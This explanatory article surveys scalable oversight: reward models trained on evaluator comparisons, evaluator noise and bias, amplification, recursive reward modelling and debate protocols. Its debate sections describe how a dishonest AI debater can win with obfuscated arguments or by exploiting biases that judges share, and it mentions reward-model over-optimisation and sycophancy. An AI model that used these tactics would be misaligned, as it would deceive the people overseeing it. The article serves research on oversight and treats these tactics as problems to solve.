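# Supervising AI through decomposed human judgements, and learning values from biased evaluators

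## Why AI training depends on human evaluators, and what it means to split their task

AI developers use human judgements to train and check their systems. A language model, the kind of system behind chatbots and coding agents, first learns to predict the next word across a very large body of text. This makes it fluent, but not necessarily truthful or likely to do what a user asks. Developers therefore show samples of its output to people called *evaluators*, ask them which samples are better, and train the model to produce output more like the samples they prefer.

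Training AI on human judgements works as long as evaluators can tell good output from bad. But few people can do this for ten thousand lines of code or a survey of medical literature, and nobody can do it quickly. *Scalable oversight* is the search for methods that let evaluators supervise AI systems that know or can do more than they do. Many of these methods rely on *decomposition*, which means splitting a hard question into sub-questions whose answers together settle it, and having people judge those instead. Researchers ask whether judging the parts can give better answers than judging the whole, and what they can learn about evaluators' values from their answers when those answers are biased.

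Most of the evidence comes from theory and experiment. As of October 2026, *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) reported no documented case of a leading AI company using scalable oversight protocols in production.

### From ratings to a reward

Suppose a health ministry asks an AI system to review the research on a cancer screening test. The system returns eighty pages on 120 studies and concludes that offering the test to everyone over 50 would do more good than harm. To train the system on tasks like this, its developer has it write two reviews, A and B, and asks an evaluator which is better.

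Comparing reviews may be easier for the evaluator than giving each a mark out of ten. Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, found that people in some domains compare more easily than they score, and that comparisons are just as useful for learning what they prefer. Their evaluators watched pairs of one- to two-second video clips of simulated robots and Atari games, and took three to five seconds to judge each pair. About an hour of this feedback taught a simulated robot to do a backflip, a movement with no obvious scoring formula.

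Even at that pace, people cannot rate every output that training requires. Developers therefore fit a *reward model*, a second model that predicts which outputs evaluators prefer. It gives each review a score, $r_A$ and $r_B$, and the usual link between scores and choices is the Bradley–Terry model, a formula from 1952:

$$P(A \text{ preferred to } B) = \sigma(r_A - r_B) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r_A - r_B)}}$$

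The sigmoid function $\sigma$ turns any number into a probability. If review A scores 2 and review B scores 1, the difference is 1 and the predicted chance that the evaluator picks A is about 73%. Equal scores give 50%, and a difference of 3 gives 95%. Christiano and colleagues compare the scores to Elo ratings in chess, where the gap between two players' ratings predicts how often one beats the other. The prediction depends only on the gap, so scores of 102 and 101 would also give 73%. A high score therefore means only that evaluators would probably prefer the review to a lower-scoring one, not that the review is good.

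Fitting the model means adjusting its scores to make the evaluators' actual choices as probable as possible. If the evaluator picks A, as predicted, the two scores move slightly further apart. If she picks B, they move closer together, and the adjustment is nearly three times as large because the model gave B only a 27% chance.

The reward model then stands in for the evaluator. The AI system writes answers, the reward model scores them, and a reinforcement learning algorithm makes high-scoring answers more probable. Developers usually add a penalty for drifting away from the model they started with, so that training maximises

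$$\text{expected score} - \tau \times \text{distance from the starting model}$$

where $\tau$ sets the strength of the penalty and the distance (technically a Kullback–Leibler divergence) measures how far the probabilities of the system's answers have moved. The penalty is there because the reward model is only an estimate. Liu, Shi and Sun (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, describe what happens when training pushes too hard against it: the system arrives at answers that score well without being good, often repetitive or padded ones. Some developers skip the separate reward model and train directly on the comparisons, but the most common method of that kind, direct preference optimisation, assumes the same Bradley–Terry formula.

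With InstructGPT, OpenAI extended this method to a general-purpose assistant. In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) hired 40 contractors, who wrote model answers for the system to imitate and then ranked its outputs on some 33,000 prompts. Evaluators preferred the outputs of a model with 1.3 billion parameters trained this way to those of GPT-3 without this training, which had more than a hundred times as many parameters. The paper acknowledges that the method aims at the stated preferences of one particular group, mostly the contractors and the researchers who instructed them, rather than "human values" in any broader sense.

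Training now relies less on people in some areas. Programs can often check mathematics or code, and AI systems supply many of the comparisons that contractors used to make. Liu and colleagues treat both as complements to human ratings. Automatic checks work only where a program can verify the answer, which it can't do for a question such as whether cancer screening does more good than harm. AI judges have their own biases, so many developers keep some human supervision as a reference point. Voudouris, Roberts-Gaal and colleagues (2026) go further in *AI alignment is a human problem*, finding human judgement at every stage of training a system to behave as people want, from the choice of data to the final audit.

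The reward model therefore learns whatever evaluators respond to, since the formula has no separate term for truth. According to *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a monograph on deep learning theory, the score represents "whatever aspects of the response the annotator or feedback system is using". These may include accuracy, but they may also include length, which can be mistaken for helpfulness, or a confident tone, which evaluators sometimes reward even when the answer is wrong, as the textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) warns.

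### Why evaluators give wrong answers

*AI Safety Needs Social Scientists* (Irving and Askell, 2019), the most influential statement of the problem, lists four reasons why a person may answer a question wrongly. All four apply to the screening review.

People have cognitive and ethical biases, such as favouring their own group, and a direct question tends to draw out a fast, intuitive reaction when the developer wants a mixture of intuition and deliberate thought. People also lack knowledge. Irving and Askell note that deciding whether an injury amounts to malpractice may require both medicine and law, and some questions call for more specialisms than any one person has. Even an evaluator who understands each of the 120 studies might be unable to hold them all in mind. Finally, what counts as correct may depend on a community. In a trust game, one player hands money to another, who decides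 how much to return, and the right amount may be at least half in one community and something different in another. An experimenter could learn the local norm by asking past players how much one *should* return, which is a different quantity from how much most players *do* return.

Unaided human judgement can be poor on the kinds of task that AI oversight involves. In *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety*, Shi, Christ and colleagues (2026) collected 35,613 judgements from 416 people on 3,957 items, from tasks that included checking facts, spotting unsafe plans by AI agents and detecting lies by AI models. Without AI help, committees of three matched the *reference answer*, the answer that the experimenters treat as correct, 62.5% of the time. The researchers deliberately chose tasks on which both people and models make mistakes, so this figure does not estimate the error rate in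 ordinary rating work.

We can only call an answer wrong if we have some idea of the right one. For questions about values, Irving and Askell propose a thought experiment in which someone points out the evaluator's biases in a way that helps her avoid them, gives her all the knowledge in the world, and lets her think for as long as she likes. The target is "the answer they give then, after these limitations have been removed". Philosophers call this end state *reflective equilibrium*.

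Irving and Askell doubt that the answer at the end of reflection is well defined for real people. The definition suggests that each person has a rational agent inside, with settled values that would show once errors were removed. They quote the economist Robert Sugden against this view, and point out that moral judgement comes from a messy combination of brain areas in which reasoning plays a limited part. If no such agent exists, the answer could depend on how the person reached it, for instance on which bias somebody pointed out first. They also expect people to go on disagreeing after any amount of reflection. They advise treating the concept with caution, and building systems that recognise such disagreements and hold back or return the matter to people. The doubt matters much less for the factual parts of a judgement, since the number of deaths a test prevents does not depend on anyone's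 reflection.

### Splitting the screening review

An evaluator who must judge whether the review's conclusion is right could read all eighty pages and form an impression, or answer a set of narrower questions.

| Sub-question | What settles it | Kind |
|---|---|---|
| Did the search find the relevant studies? | A second search, compared with the first | Factual |
| Does the review report each study correctly? | Reading the study beside its summary, 120 times | Factual |
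| How much weight does each study deserve? | Judgement about methods | Factual, but experts may differ |
| Do the combined figures follow from the studies? | Arithmetic | Factual |
| Do the deaths prevented outweigh the false alarms and needless operations? | How much one cares about each | Value |

Each answer is a *sub-judgement*, and the *aggregation rule* combines the sub-judgements into a verdict on the whole. If the rule is "all must be true", one failed check is enough to reject the review. Under a majority rule, a review that passes four checks but fails on the arithmetic could be approved, even if the correct figures would reverse its conclusion. Two ways of organising such a split are debate, in which two AI systems argue opposite sides before a human judge, and amplification, in which a person delegates sub-questions to assistants and a model learns to imitate the result.

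Splitting a task still leaves parts that require judgement. In *Automated alignment is harder than you think*, Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) distinguish *crisp* tasks, on which experts reliably agree about what is correct, from *fuzzy* tasks, which have no clear criteria. Checking the arithmetic is a crisp task, but weighing the studies is fuzzy and remains so after the split. Bowkis and colleagues still consider decomposition useful if people judge each part more reliably than they would judge the whole. They regard it as an open question whether the kind of research tasks they have in mind meet that condition.

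Splitting a task can also leave out the question the evaluation was meant to answer. Shi and colleagues describe an earlier experiment on detecting deception by AI systems, in which the sub-questions covered what a conversation was about but not whether the AI system in it was behaving suspiciously. In the screening case, an evaluator could verify all 120 summaries without noticing that the review had answered a question about people over 70.

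### Noise and bias

Evaluators make two kinds of error. *Noise* varies at random from one judgement to the next, as when a tired evaluator misreads a table that her colleague reads correctly. *Bias* is error in a consistent direction.

Averaging evaluators' judgements reduces noise. If three evaluators each answer a yes-or-no question correctly 80% of the time, and their mistakes are independent, the majority is right about 90% of the time. Real gains are smaller. *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (Stiennon et al., 2020) reports that taking the majority view of three labellers who compared summaries of texts, rather than one labeller's view, raised agreement with the researchers from 72% to 77%. If the labellers' disagreements with the researchers had been independent and the comparisons equally difficult, the figure would have been about 81%. Perhaps everybody was nearly guessing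 on some pairs, or perhaps the labellers shared leanings that the researchers lacked; these figures are consistent with either explanation. Agreement with the researchers is also an imperfect measure of correctness, since on the hardest pairs the researchers agreed with one another only about 65% of the time.

Averaging evaluators' judgements does not remove a bias they share. Suppose the review argues that screening works because patients whose cancer the test detects live longer after diagnosis. This is a well-known error. A man whose cancer kills him at 70 survives three years after diagnosis if doctors find it at 67 and ten years if a test finds it at 60, though he dies on the same day. If most evaluators accept the argument, a majority vote is less accurate than a single evaluator. When each has only a 40% chance of being right, a majority of three is right 35% of the time, and a larger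 panel does worse still. Experts can share a bias too. Bowkis and colleagues cite the nineteenth-century physicists who widely accepted, without good evidence, a luminiferous aether, a medium supposed to carry light.

Irving (2025), in *Dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight*, observes that a procedure can overcome random error by asking the same question enough times, but can avoid systematic error only by asking a different question. In the screening case, the better question is how many people died in the screened group and how many in the unscreened one. Decomposition is attractive partly because it lets the designer choose the questions. It is also risky, because the designer may choose a sub-question that people get wrong.

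Standard training methods make more allowance for noise than for bias. Christiano and colleagues designed their reward model on the assumption that an evaluator answers at random 10% of the time. Random answers favour neither side, so this correction cannot represent someone who always prefers the longer review. Testing the finished system with the same evaluators does not expose the problem either. Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019), in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, called that practice "perilous". A good result shows that the system has fitted its evaluators' ratings, but not that those ratings capture what people care about. One result of such fitting is sycophancy, a model's tendency to agree with users even when they are wrong.

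### Facts and values in one answer

The last row of the table differs from the others because no study can settle it. In practice, evaluators rarely judge values separately from facts. Irving and Askell point out that a question about which answer is "better" covers both, so a system trained on such questions might learn to produce "rain falls from clouds" along with "many people dislike rain". Even applying a rule that expresses a value depends on facts. For example, a system must be able to recognise gender to apply a rule that mentions it, and Irving and Askell cite commercial classifiers that erred on 1% of white men and up to 34% of black women.

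Some invented figures show why the mixture matters. Suppose that for every 1,000 people screened, the test prevents 3 deaths and causes 60 false alarms, or 20 per death prevented. Anna reads the figures correctly but would accept at most 10 false alarms per death prevented, so she rejects the review's conclusion. Ben would accept 40, but he has misread a table and believes the test prevents only one death, or one per 60 false alarms, so he rejects the conclusion too. A reward model trained on their verdicts receives the same signal from both, although Ben should have accepted the conclusion by his own standards. Separate questions about the number of deaths prevented and the acceptable rate of false alarms would reveal that they rejected it for different reasons.

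That still leaves the acceptable rate, which only Anna and Ben can supply. *Human-AI Complementarity*, a post on the Alignment Forum, accepts that people can be mistaken about their own values and what those values imply for real decisions, but holds that people are by definition the source of information about them. *The Cognitive Science of AI Alignment*, by Voudouris, Roberts-Gaal and colleagues, describes values as not directly observable, dependent on context and liable to change. It cites decades of research in which irrelevant alternatives shifted people's choices and arbitrary starting numbers shifted their estimates. Ben might say 40 when the question mentions the deaths first and 15 when it mentions the needless operations first. One of those answers may reflect his values and the other a bias, or he may have had no settled number before he was asked.

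## Theory: how checking parts can settle a question too large for one evaluator

Someone still has to answer the five sub-questions about the screening review, and one of them, whether the review reports each study correctly, consists of 120 separate questions. Three proposals from 2018 (amplification, recursive reward modelling and debate) give most of this work to AI systems and leave people only the questions small enough for them to judge.

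### Amplification

*Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts* (Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei, 2018) starts with a person and an untrained model. The person receives a question, thinks of a sub-question that would help, and passes it to a copy of the model. After several such exchanges, she uses the copies' answers to answer the original question, and the model is trained to give the same answer by itself.

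At first the copies return nonsense, so she can answer only what she could have answered alone. The model learns to imitate those easy answers. She can then break a slightly harder question into easy ones for the copies. Their help makes her answer a little better than what the model would produce alone, and the model trains on that answer. On the podcast AXRP (2021), the researcher Beth Barnes described the result as a model that imitates an ever deeper tree of helpers. If each person asks five sub-questions and the tree has four levels below the top, the model imitates 781 people without anyone having to assemble them. To save the person's time, a second model learns to imitate how she splits questions and combines answers.

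Suppose the task is to compare two designs for a city's public transport. The person might ask which design is more useful, which costs more and what could go wrong with each, and the copies might split the cost into construction, maintenance and disruption. Combining the answers takes value judgements, such as how much a cost today matters compared with one in twenty years. The hope is that the model learns these values from how the person combines the answers, without anyone writing them down as a formula.

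The split does not have to be efficient. If ten copies working together do 10% better than one, the model still has something better than itself to imitate. But the method depends on a person being able to coordinate several copies so that they outperform one. Christiano and colleagues find this plausible because human organisations often outperform individuals, despite office politics that copies of a model would not have.

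The paper reports tests of the training loop on five small computing tasks. In one, a shuffling rule moves each of 64 items to a new place, and the model must say where an item ends up after many shuffles. To find its place after 40 shuffles, one can ask where it is after 20, and then where an item starting from there would be after another 20. The model learned all five tasks almost as fast as one trained on correct answers. It needed only 6,000 to 24,000 demonstrations of how to split a question, depending on the task, while training on correct answers used tens of millions of examples. But a short program did the splitting instead of a person, and the smallest questions, such as where a single shuffle sends an item, always received the correct answer. The tests therefore show that the loop can work when both the splitting and the smallest answers are right, but they give no evidence that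 people can split real questions.

### Recursive reward modelling

In *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling*, Leike, Krueger and colleagues (2018) keep the reward model of ordinary training but give the evaluator AI assistants. The developer first trains an agent on tasks that people can judge unaided. This agent then helps the evaluator judge a second agent's work on a harder task, the second helps her judge a third, and so on. If an agent is being trained to write a fantasy novel, for instance, an unaided evaluator would have to read every draft. Assistants could summarise the plot, check the grammar and describe how each character develops, and she would use these reports to score the novel. Leike and colleagues treat the scheme as a form of amplification that uses a reward model instead of imitation.

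Recursive reward modeling assumes that judging work is easier than doing it. That seems right for novels and research papers, but it fails for yes-or-no questions, where checking an answer can be as hard as finding it. Leike and colleagues suggest also asking for an explanation, which is usually easier to check than to produce. Each assistant's task must also be simpler and narrower than the task the assistant helps to judge.

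If the checklist omits something, such as the age group in the screening review, training can push the reviews in any direction on that point without lowering their scores. One agent could propose the list and another could look for omissions. Leike and colleagues leave open whether an assistant's small mistakes would cause larger ones in the next agent. If developers could limit these errors, they could justify trusting the last agent with an argument like mathematical induction, moving from each agent to the next.

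### Debate

*AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) uses opposing AI systems instead of assistants. Two systems, Alice and Bob, each answer a question and then take turns making short statements. A human judge decides which of them said the most useful true thing, and that system wins while the other loses. After training, the developer can skip the debate and use the opening answer.

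Suppose Alice and Bob are debating where a user should go on holiday. Alice proposes Alaska and Bob proposes Bali. Alice objects that the user's passport will not arrive in time for Bali, and Bob replies that an express service takes two weeks. The debate ends when one side no longer expects to change the judge's mind. A full comparison would cover beaches, prices, the weather in February and all other destinations, but the judge hears only one line of argument. If both sides argue well, this line is evidence about all the others, because each debater has attacked wherever the opponent was weakest. Similarly, a novice who cannot evaluate a single move in a game of Go can still count the score at the end and see which player was better.

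A debater who switches to Hawaii halfway through loses, because they have conceded that their first answer was not the best. Alice and Bob may also give the same answer, so neither has to defend a falsehood. The method depends on the claim that in this game "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie".

### What perfect debaters could settle

Irving and colleagues proved a version of this claim for idealised players. They gave the debaters unlimited computing power and replaced the human judge with a program that runs in polynomial time, meaning that its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the question's length. With a suitable judge of this kind, the best play leads to the right answer for any problem in PSPACE, the class of yes-or-no problems that a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes. Checking $2^{100}$ cases one at a time would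 take far too long in practice, but it needs little memory because the computer can reuse the same memory for each case.

Counting primes shows how a weak judge can settle such a question. There are six primes below 16 (2, 3, 5, 7, 11 and 13), but suppose Alice says there are seven. She must also say how many lie in each half of the range, and because the two counts must add up to seven, at least one is false. She correctly says there are four below 8, but claims three from 8 to 15, which is one too many. Bob points to the upper half. Alice splits it again, claiming one prime from 8 to 11 and two from 12 to 15, and Bob points to 12–15. He then points to 14–15, where she claims one prime, and finally to 15, which she says is that prime. The judge checks that 15 is 3 × 5 and gives Bob the win.

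The judge has only added small numbers and tested one of them. Each round halves the range, so four rounds are enough for 16 numbers and a hundred for $2^{100}$. If Alice had told the truth at the start, Bob would have had no winning reply.

The general proof uses the same alternation of moves. Alice can win on question $q$ exactly when

$$\exists x_0\, \forall x_1\, \exists x_2 \cdots\; H(q, x_0, x_1, x_2, \ldots) = 1$$

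In words, Alice has an opening statement $x_0$ such that, whatever Bob replies ($x_1$), she has a statement $x_2$, and so on until the judge $H$ decides in her favour. With no debaters, the judge can settle only problems in P, which it can solve alone. With Alice alone, it can settle problems in NP, whose solutions are easy to check. With both debaters and a number of turns that grows with the length of the question, it can settle problems in PSPACE, because every PSPACE problem can be written as a formula of this form.

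The judge does not have to read much of a debate to decide it. In *Debate is efficient with your time*, by Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2026), Alice writes down every intermediate value of a calculation and Bob names the one he disputes. If the calculation has about a million steps, the judge reads 20 bits to learn which step Bob means and three more to check it. The paper proves that reading a number of bits proportional to the logarithm of the question's length is enough to settle any question that debate can efficiently decide. These are bits in a formal transcript, though, and a human judge may need a lot of background to understand even one sentence.

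### The factored cognition hypothesis

Debate and amplification can work with people only if some chain of steps, each small enough for a person to judge, leads to the answer. The research non-profit Ought (2018) studied this idea, which it called *factored cognition*. In its scheme, each person works on one question for perhaps 15 minutes and can take notes, ask sub-questions or reply. Different people answer the sub-questions, and the only context they have is the sub-question itself. *(When) Is Truth-telling Favored in AI Debate?* (2019) compares factored cognition to the way a debate eventually narrows to a claim that is easy to verify.

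People who each see only a fragment of a problem could together run any algorithm, since they could follow a computer program line by line. Ought is unsure whether they could come up with the right program. Its example is an exercise halfway through a mathematics textbook. A student who reaches it has spent weeks building up concepts and a feel for the subject, and a relay of strangers with 15 minutes each would have to put all of that into writing.

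Barnes and Christiano, in *Debate update* (2020), work with a weaker form of the hypothesis. They find it plausible that much of what a model knows is supported by an argument that people could follow step by step, even if the argument is enormous and the model reached the answer by other means. But they note that experts are often justified in being 90% confident of something without being able to write down, in a reasonable time, an argument that a layperson could check. The experts' confidence may come from having seen many similar cases.

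### Obfuscated arguments

Even when such an argument exists, the debaters may be unable to find the mistake in a false argument. In the prime-counting debate, Bob had to know which half of the range contained the false count. A debater with unlimited computing power can work this out, but a real AI system may detect that a claim is false without being able to locate the error in the argument for it.

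RSA-2048 is a 617-digit number made by multiplying two secret primes. A quick test shows that it is not prime but does not reveal its factors. Suppose Alice claims that it is prime, divides the possible factors into a thousand ranges, and states that each range contains no factor. At most two of these statements are false. Bob knows that the argument fails somewhere, but neither he nor Alice knows where. Locating the flaw would require finding a factor, which no known method can do in a feasible time. If Bob picks a range at random, he will almost certainly pick a true statement and lose.

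Barnes and Christiano call this an *obfuscated argument*. The RSA case does not worry them much, since a judge could learn to distrust arguments that depend on factoring. They are more concerned that people debating physics problems could construct similar arguments for all the questions they had been studying. A debater can do this by relying on sub-claims that would probably be true if the debater's answer were right and would have about an even chance of being true if it were wrong.

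They also give a version in pure logic. To defend a false claim F, Alice picks a statement A that is as likely to be true as false, and asserts both "A" and "if A, then F". Exactly one of these is false, the second if A is true and the first if A is false. She can split each assertion again in the same way, using a fresh statement each time, which gives four assertions, one of them false. After ten rounds there are 1,024 assertions, and only one is false.

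An honest argument with 1,024 steps would look almost the same to the judge, because nearly every step of the dishonest argument also passes inspection. A dishonest critic of the honest argument can also claim, as Bob does here, that there must be a mistake somewhere. Barnes and Christiano conclude that we can trust an argument only if it is short enough for a random search to find a flaw, or "robust enough that it is correct unless it has many flaws". By their account, debate between debaters with limited computing power reaches only the class MA, rather than PSPACE. MA is roughly the class of problems with proofs short enough to write out and check in full. They suspect that the same limit applies to amplification, where the person may split a question into sub-questions that the model cannot answer.

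### Writing the argument out in full

*Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2024) responds by removing the recursion. Alice writes out her whole argument, down to steps that a person could judge, and predicts how a person would judge each one. Bob points to one step, and the judge checks only that step. Bob can read the entire argument and predict human judgements as well as Alice can, so finding a flaw takes him little more computation than executing the argument in full. Alice can no longer win by claiming that RSA-2048 has no factors in any of a thousand ranges, because she would have to write out some $10^{308}$ divisions.

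*Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments*, a 2024 post about this work, applies the method to a review of whether caffeine helps students learn. Many steps of such a review require human judgement, such as deciding whether a study has clear methodological flaws. Alice predicts all of these judgements, and a person has to make at most one of them.

A model may answer a question in a million steps by using shortcuts it learned in training, but the version that people can follow might take the square of that number, a trillion, which is too many for Alice to write out. She could write the short version and expand a step only when Bob challenges it, but this brings back both the recursion and the problem of obfuscated arguments, because neither side may know whether the challenged step is correct.

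The post explores letting Bob test whether Alice could have answered the sub-questions she claims to have answered. In the RSA case, he can multiply two primes he chooses and ask a fresh copy of Alice about the factors of the product. If the copy cannot answer, Alice probably could not have answered the original questions either. This works because Bob can easily produce new problems whose answers he knows. The post also describes problems based on cryptographic hash functions where he cannot do this, and it offers no general protocol.

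### Making the proposer find the error

*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026, a corrected version of a 2025 paper) keeps the recursion but changes who has to find the error. Alice splits her claim as before, and Bob gives the probability that each part is true. Alice then chooses a part where she thinks Bob's probability is wrong and says whether it is too high or too low. They debate that part in the same way until they reach a question that a person judges. Alice earns points for correctly identifying errors in Bob's probabilities.

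Suppose Alice splits a false claim into ten parts, one of them false, and neither debater knows which. Bob gives each part a 90% chance of being true. Whichever part Alice chooses is probably true, so Bob is off by only 10 percentage points and she gains little. If she splits that part into ten and hides a flaw again, his error shrinks to about one point. Alice no longer benefits from an obfuscated argument, because she cannot find the flaw either.

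Bob could use the same vagueness against a true claim. If an honest argument has ten parts that must all hold, he can say that exactly one is false but that he does not know which. This denies the conclusion entirely, even though each of his ten estimates is off by at most 10 points. An honest Alice therefore needs a *stable* argument. If each sub-answer has a probability of at most $\epsilon$ of being wrong, the probability that the conclusion changes must be at most $\rho\epsilon$, for some modest number $\rho$. When all ten parts must hold, $\rho$ is 10. If Alice knows only unstable arguments for a true claim, she loses. Brown-Cohen and colleagues accept this error because it is on the side of safety, since the protocol cannot distinguish such arguments from false ones.

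They proved that, for any strategy Alice might use, some Bob with computing power comparable to hers can keep her from profiting on average from false answers. But the bound on Bob's computation contains the factor $2^{3q}$, where $q$ is the number of parts. That factor is about 33,000 for five parts and over a billion for ten. The proof also builds Bob's strategy by repeatedly comparing his estimates with the truth, so it gives no practical way to find him. Training would have to find a similar strategy without those comparisons.

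### Rejecting fragile arguments

Li, Xun and Chen, who helped correct the paper, later wrote a simpler protocol with Brown-Cohen in *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (2026). Alice splits her claim into parts and says whether each is true or false. Her answers must imply her conclusion under an agreed rule for combining them. If Bob shows that the conclusion is too sensitive to errors in the parts, Alice loses at once. Otherwise, he picks one part at random, and they repeat the process with that part until they reach a question for the human judge.

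Suppose both sides agree that a claim is true if most of 99 published papers support it. The claim is in fact false, so at most 49 papers do. If Alice names 66 papers that she says support it, at least 17 of those 66 statements are false, and Bob has at least a 1 in 4 chance of exposing a lie by checking one at random. If she names only 50, as few as one of her statements may be false, and his chance may be only 1 in 50.

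| Aggregation rule | Papers said to support the claim | Fewest false statements if the claim is false | Chance that one check finds one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Majority | 66 of 99 | 17 | 26% |
| Majority | 50 of 99 | 1 | 2% |
| All must support it | 99 of 99 | 1 | 1% |

Bob need not know which statements are false. He only has to work out how much the conclusion depends on each. He gives every part a weight $t_i$ of zero or more, such that any set of parts whose reversal would overturn the conclusion has a total weight of at least 1. The smallest total that satisfies this condition is the argument's *fractional block sensitivity*:

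$$\rho = \min \sum_i t_i \quad \text{subject to} \quad \sum_{i \in B} t_i \geq 1 \;\text{ for every overturning set } B$$

Bob picks part $i$ with probability $t_i/\rho$. When Alice says 66 of 99, each of the 66 papers has weight 1/17 and $\rho$ is just under 4. When she says 50, each of the 50 has weight 1 and $\rho$ is 50, so Bob can reject the argument immediately if $\rho$ is limited to 4. If Alice's conclusion is false, correcting her false answers would overturn it, so those answers form an overturning set. Their weights sum to at least 1, so Bob picks one of them with probability at least $1/\rho$.

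In the screening review, $\rho$ depends heavily on the aggregation rule. If the conclusion requires all 120 study summaries to be correct, $\rho$ is 120. If it would take at least 20 wrong summaries to overturn the conclusion, $\rho$ falls to 6. If an error about one large trial could overturn it alone, but it would take errors about 20 of the other 119 studies to do the same, the trial has weight 1 and each of the others has weight 1/20. Then $\rho$ is about 7, and Bob picks the trial roughly one time in seven. The protocol assumes the aggregation rule is already agreed, so someone must still establish how many errors the conclusion can survive, which is a separate statistical question.

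With $d$ levels of splitting, a single run exposes a false claim with probability at least $1/\rho^d$. For $\rho = 4$ and three levels, this is 1 in 64, so the chance of catching Alice is at least 63% after 64 runs and 99% after 293. By comparison, if each claim has 99 parts, the complete tree has $99^3 = 970{,}299$ questions at the bottom.

The guarantee is also stronger than that of prover-estimator debate, which holds on average over a collection of questions and so allows a system to be wrong on a few of them. The bound of Li and colleagues holds in the worst case, for each false claim and whatever Alice does. Bob does not have to adapt his strategy to hers, because following the protocol honestly is each side's best strategy regardless of what the other does. Li and colleagues expect this to make training more stable. However, an honest Alice must still be able to answer every sub-question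 and find a split with low sensitivity.

They also proved that no protocol can do fundamentally better if it treats human judgement as a black box, seeing only its answers. When every split has sensitivity of at least $\rho$ and the questions at the bottom are all different, a checker must look up at least $(1-2\varepsilon)\rho^d$ of the answers to be right with probability $1-\varepsilon$. For example, if all 120 summaries have to be correct, a checker who wants to be right 95% of the time must check at least 108 of them. This is because some small set of answers could reverse the conclusion, and a checker who looks at only a few answers will probably miss that set. The total includes the human judgements that Bob predicts for himself, so the bound is compatible with doubly-efficient debate, in which Bob may check every step and bring only one to the judge.

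Mathematical proofs and computer code often fall outside this limit because one wrong step can make them fail. Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest that debaters could supply machine-checked proofs for mathematical sub-claims and keep prover-estimator debate for questions that rest on many pieces of uncertain evidence.

### The judge as an oracle

All three replies represent human judgement as an *oracle*, a function that takes a question and returns an answer in one step. In these proofs, the oracle's answers to the smallest questions are correct by definition. The proofs therefore concern the conclusion that people would reach if they judged every step, which is true only if their judgements are correct.

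*Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* defends part of this premise. Human judgement is a computation, and so is whatever the AI system does. According to a widely held thesis about computers, any computation can imitate another with at most a polynomial slowdown, so a version of the AI system's reasoning in human-sized steps should exist, though it may have too many steps to write down. This argument does not show that people would judge the steps correctly.

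The model can accommodate noise in judges' answers. In an extension of doubly-efficient debate, Alice predicts how likely a judge is to say yes at each step, and asking the judge repeatedly shows whether her prediction is close. This check does not catch a bias that most judges share. If most judges believe that longer survival after diagnosis proves that screening works, Alice can base her argument on that inference and accurately predict their approval, so Bob loses if he challenges it. Brown-Cohen and colleagues say that prover-estimator debate leaves the problem of systematic human error unsolved.

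A low error rate on ordinary questions also gives little protection, because Alice writes the sub-claims. Even if judges answer 999 out of 1,000 typical questions correctly, a system trained to win has a reason to find the kind they get wrong and build its arguments on it. In the protocol of Li and colleagues, Bob can reject an argument for being too sensitive, but he cannot object that the judge will get a question wrong.

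Irving and colleagues anticipated several reasons people might judge debates badly. People tend to accept arguments whose conclusions they already believe, so a debater who opens with a popular falsehood may be hard to beat. A judge may also have to check a step in a proof about "free functors" and "left adjoints" without knowing what the words mean. The logic might be simple enough to follow anyway, but the judge could miss a flaw in it. Irving and colleagues consider it an empirical question whether people judge well enough, and think that if people don't, much depends on how debate fails: "Honest ignorance is fine; successful lies could be disastrous." They propose selecting and training judges, taking majority votes, and rewarding debaters who successfully argue that a question is too hard to settle.

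## How evaluators' errors add up when a question is split

In the proofs above, every small judgement is correct by definition. Real evaluators make mistakes, and splitting a question gives them more chances to make one. Suppose the conclusion of the screening review rests on 20 checks, and an evaluator gets each check right 95% of the time. If her errors are independent, so that a mistake on one check makes a mistake on another neither more nor less likely, her chance of getting all 20 right is

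$$0.95^{20} \approx 0.36$$

A panel can do better than a single evaluator. If three evaluators make every check and the majority decides, the panel is wrong only when at least two of them are, which happens 0.7% of the time. The panel's chance of getting all 20 checks right is about 86%.

This improvement depends on the evaluators making different mistakes. Suppose instead that all of them give the same wrong answer on 2.5% of checks, which is half of their errors, and that their remaining errors are independent. Adding evaluators then cannot raise the chance of getting all 20 checks right above $0.975^{20}$, or about 60%.

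| Evaluators per check | All 20 right, independent errors | All 20 right, half of errors shared |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 36% | 36% |
| 3 | 86% | 58% |
| 5 | 98% | 60% |
| No limit | 100% | 60% |

How much the mistakes matter depends on the aggregation rule. If a review must pass all 20 checks, one false alarm is enough to reject a sound review, so a lone evaluator accepts a sound review only 36% of the time. She is much better at rejecting a bad one. If one check should fail, and she is as likely to miss a flaw as to raise a false alarm, she approves the review only 2% of the time, because she has to miss the flaw and raise no false alarm on the other 19 checks.

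That figure applies to flaws in random places, but training for approval favours flaws that evaluators miss. If the flaw falls where all evaluators share a bias, even a very large panel approves the review about 62% of the time, because only a shared false alarm on another check can prevent approval.

One evaluator's errors can also coincide across checks. She might get every check wrong on the one review in twenty that she reads while exhausted, and every check right on the rest. She still gets 95% of individual checks right, but she gets all 20 right on 95% of reviews, instead of the 36% expected if her errors were independent. Predicting how a split will perform therefore requires knowing which errors occur together as well as the average error rate.

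### Condorcet's jury theorem

The Marquis de Condorcet worked out the general case for voting in 1785. Suppose an odd number $n$ of people vote on a yes-or-no question, and each is right with probability $p$, independently of the others. The majority is right with probability

$$P_n = \sum_{k=(n+1)/2}^{n} \binom{n}{k}\, p^k (1-p)^{n-k}$$

If $p$ is above one half, this probability rises as the group grows and approaches 1. With $p = 0.6$, a group of 11 is right 75% of the time and a group of 101 about 98%. If $p$ is below one half, the probability falls towards 0.

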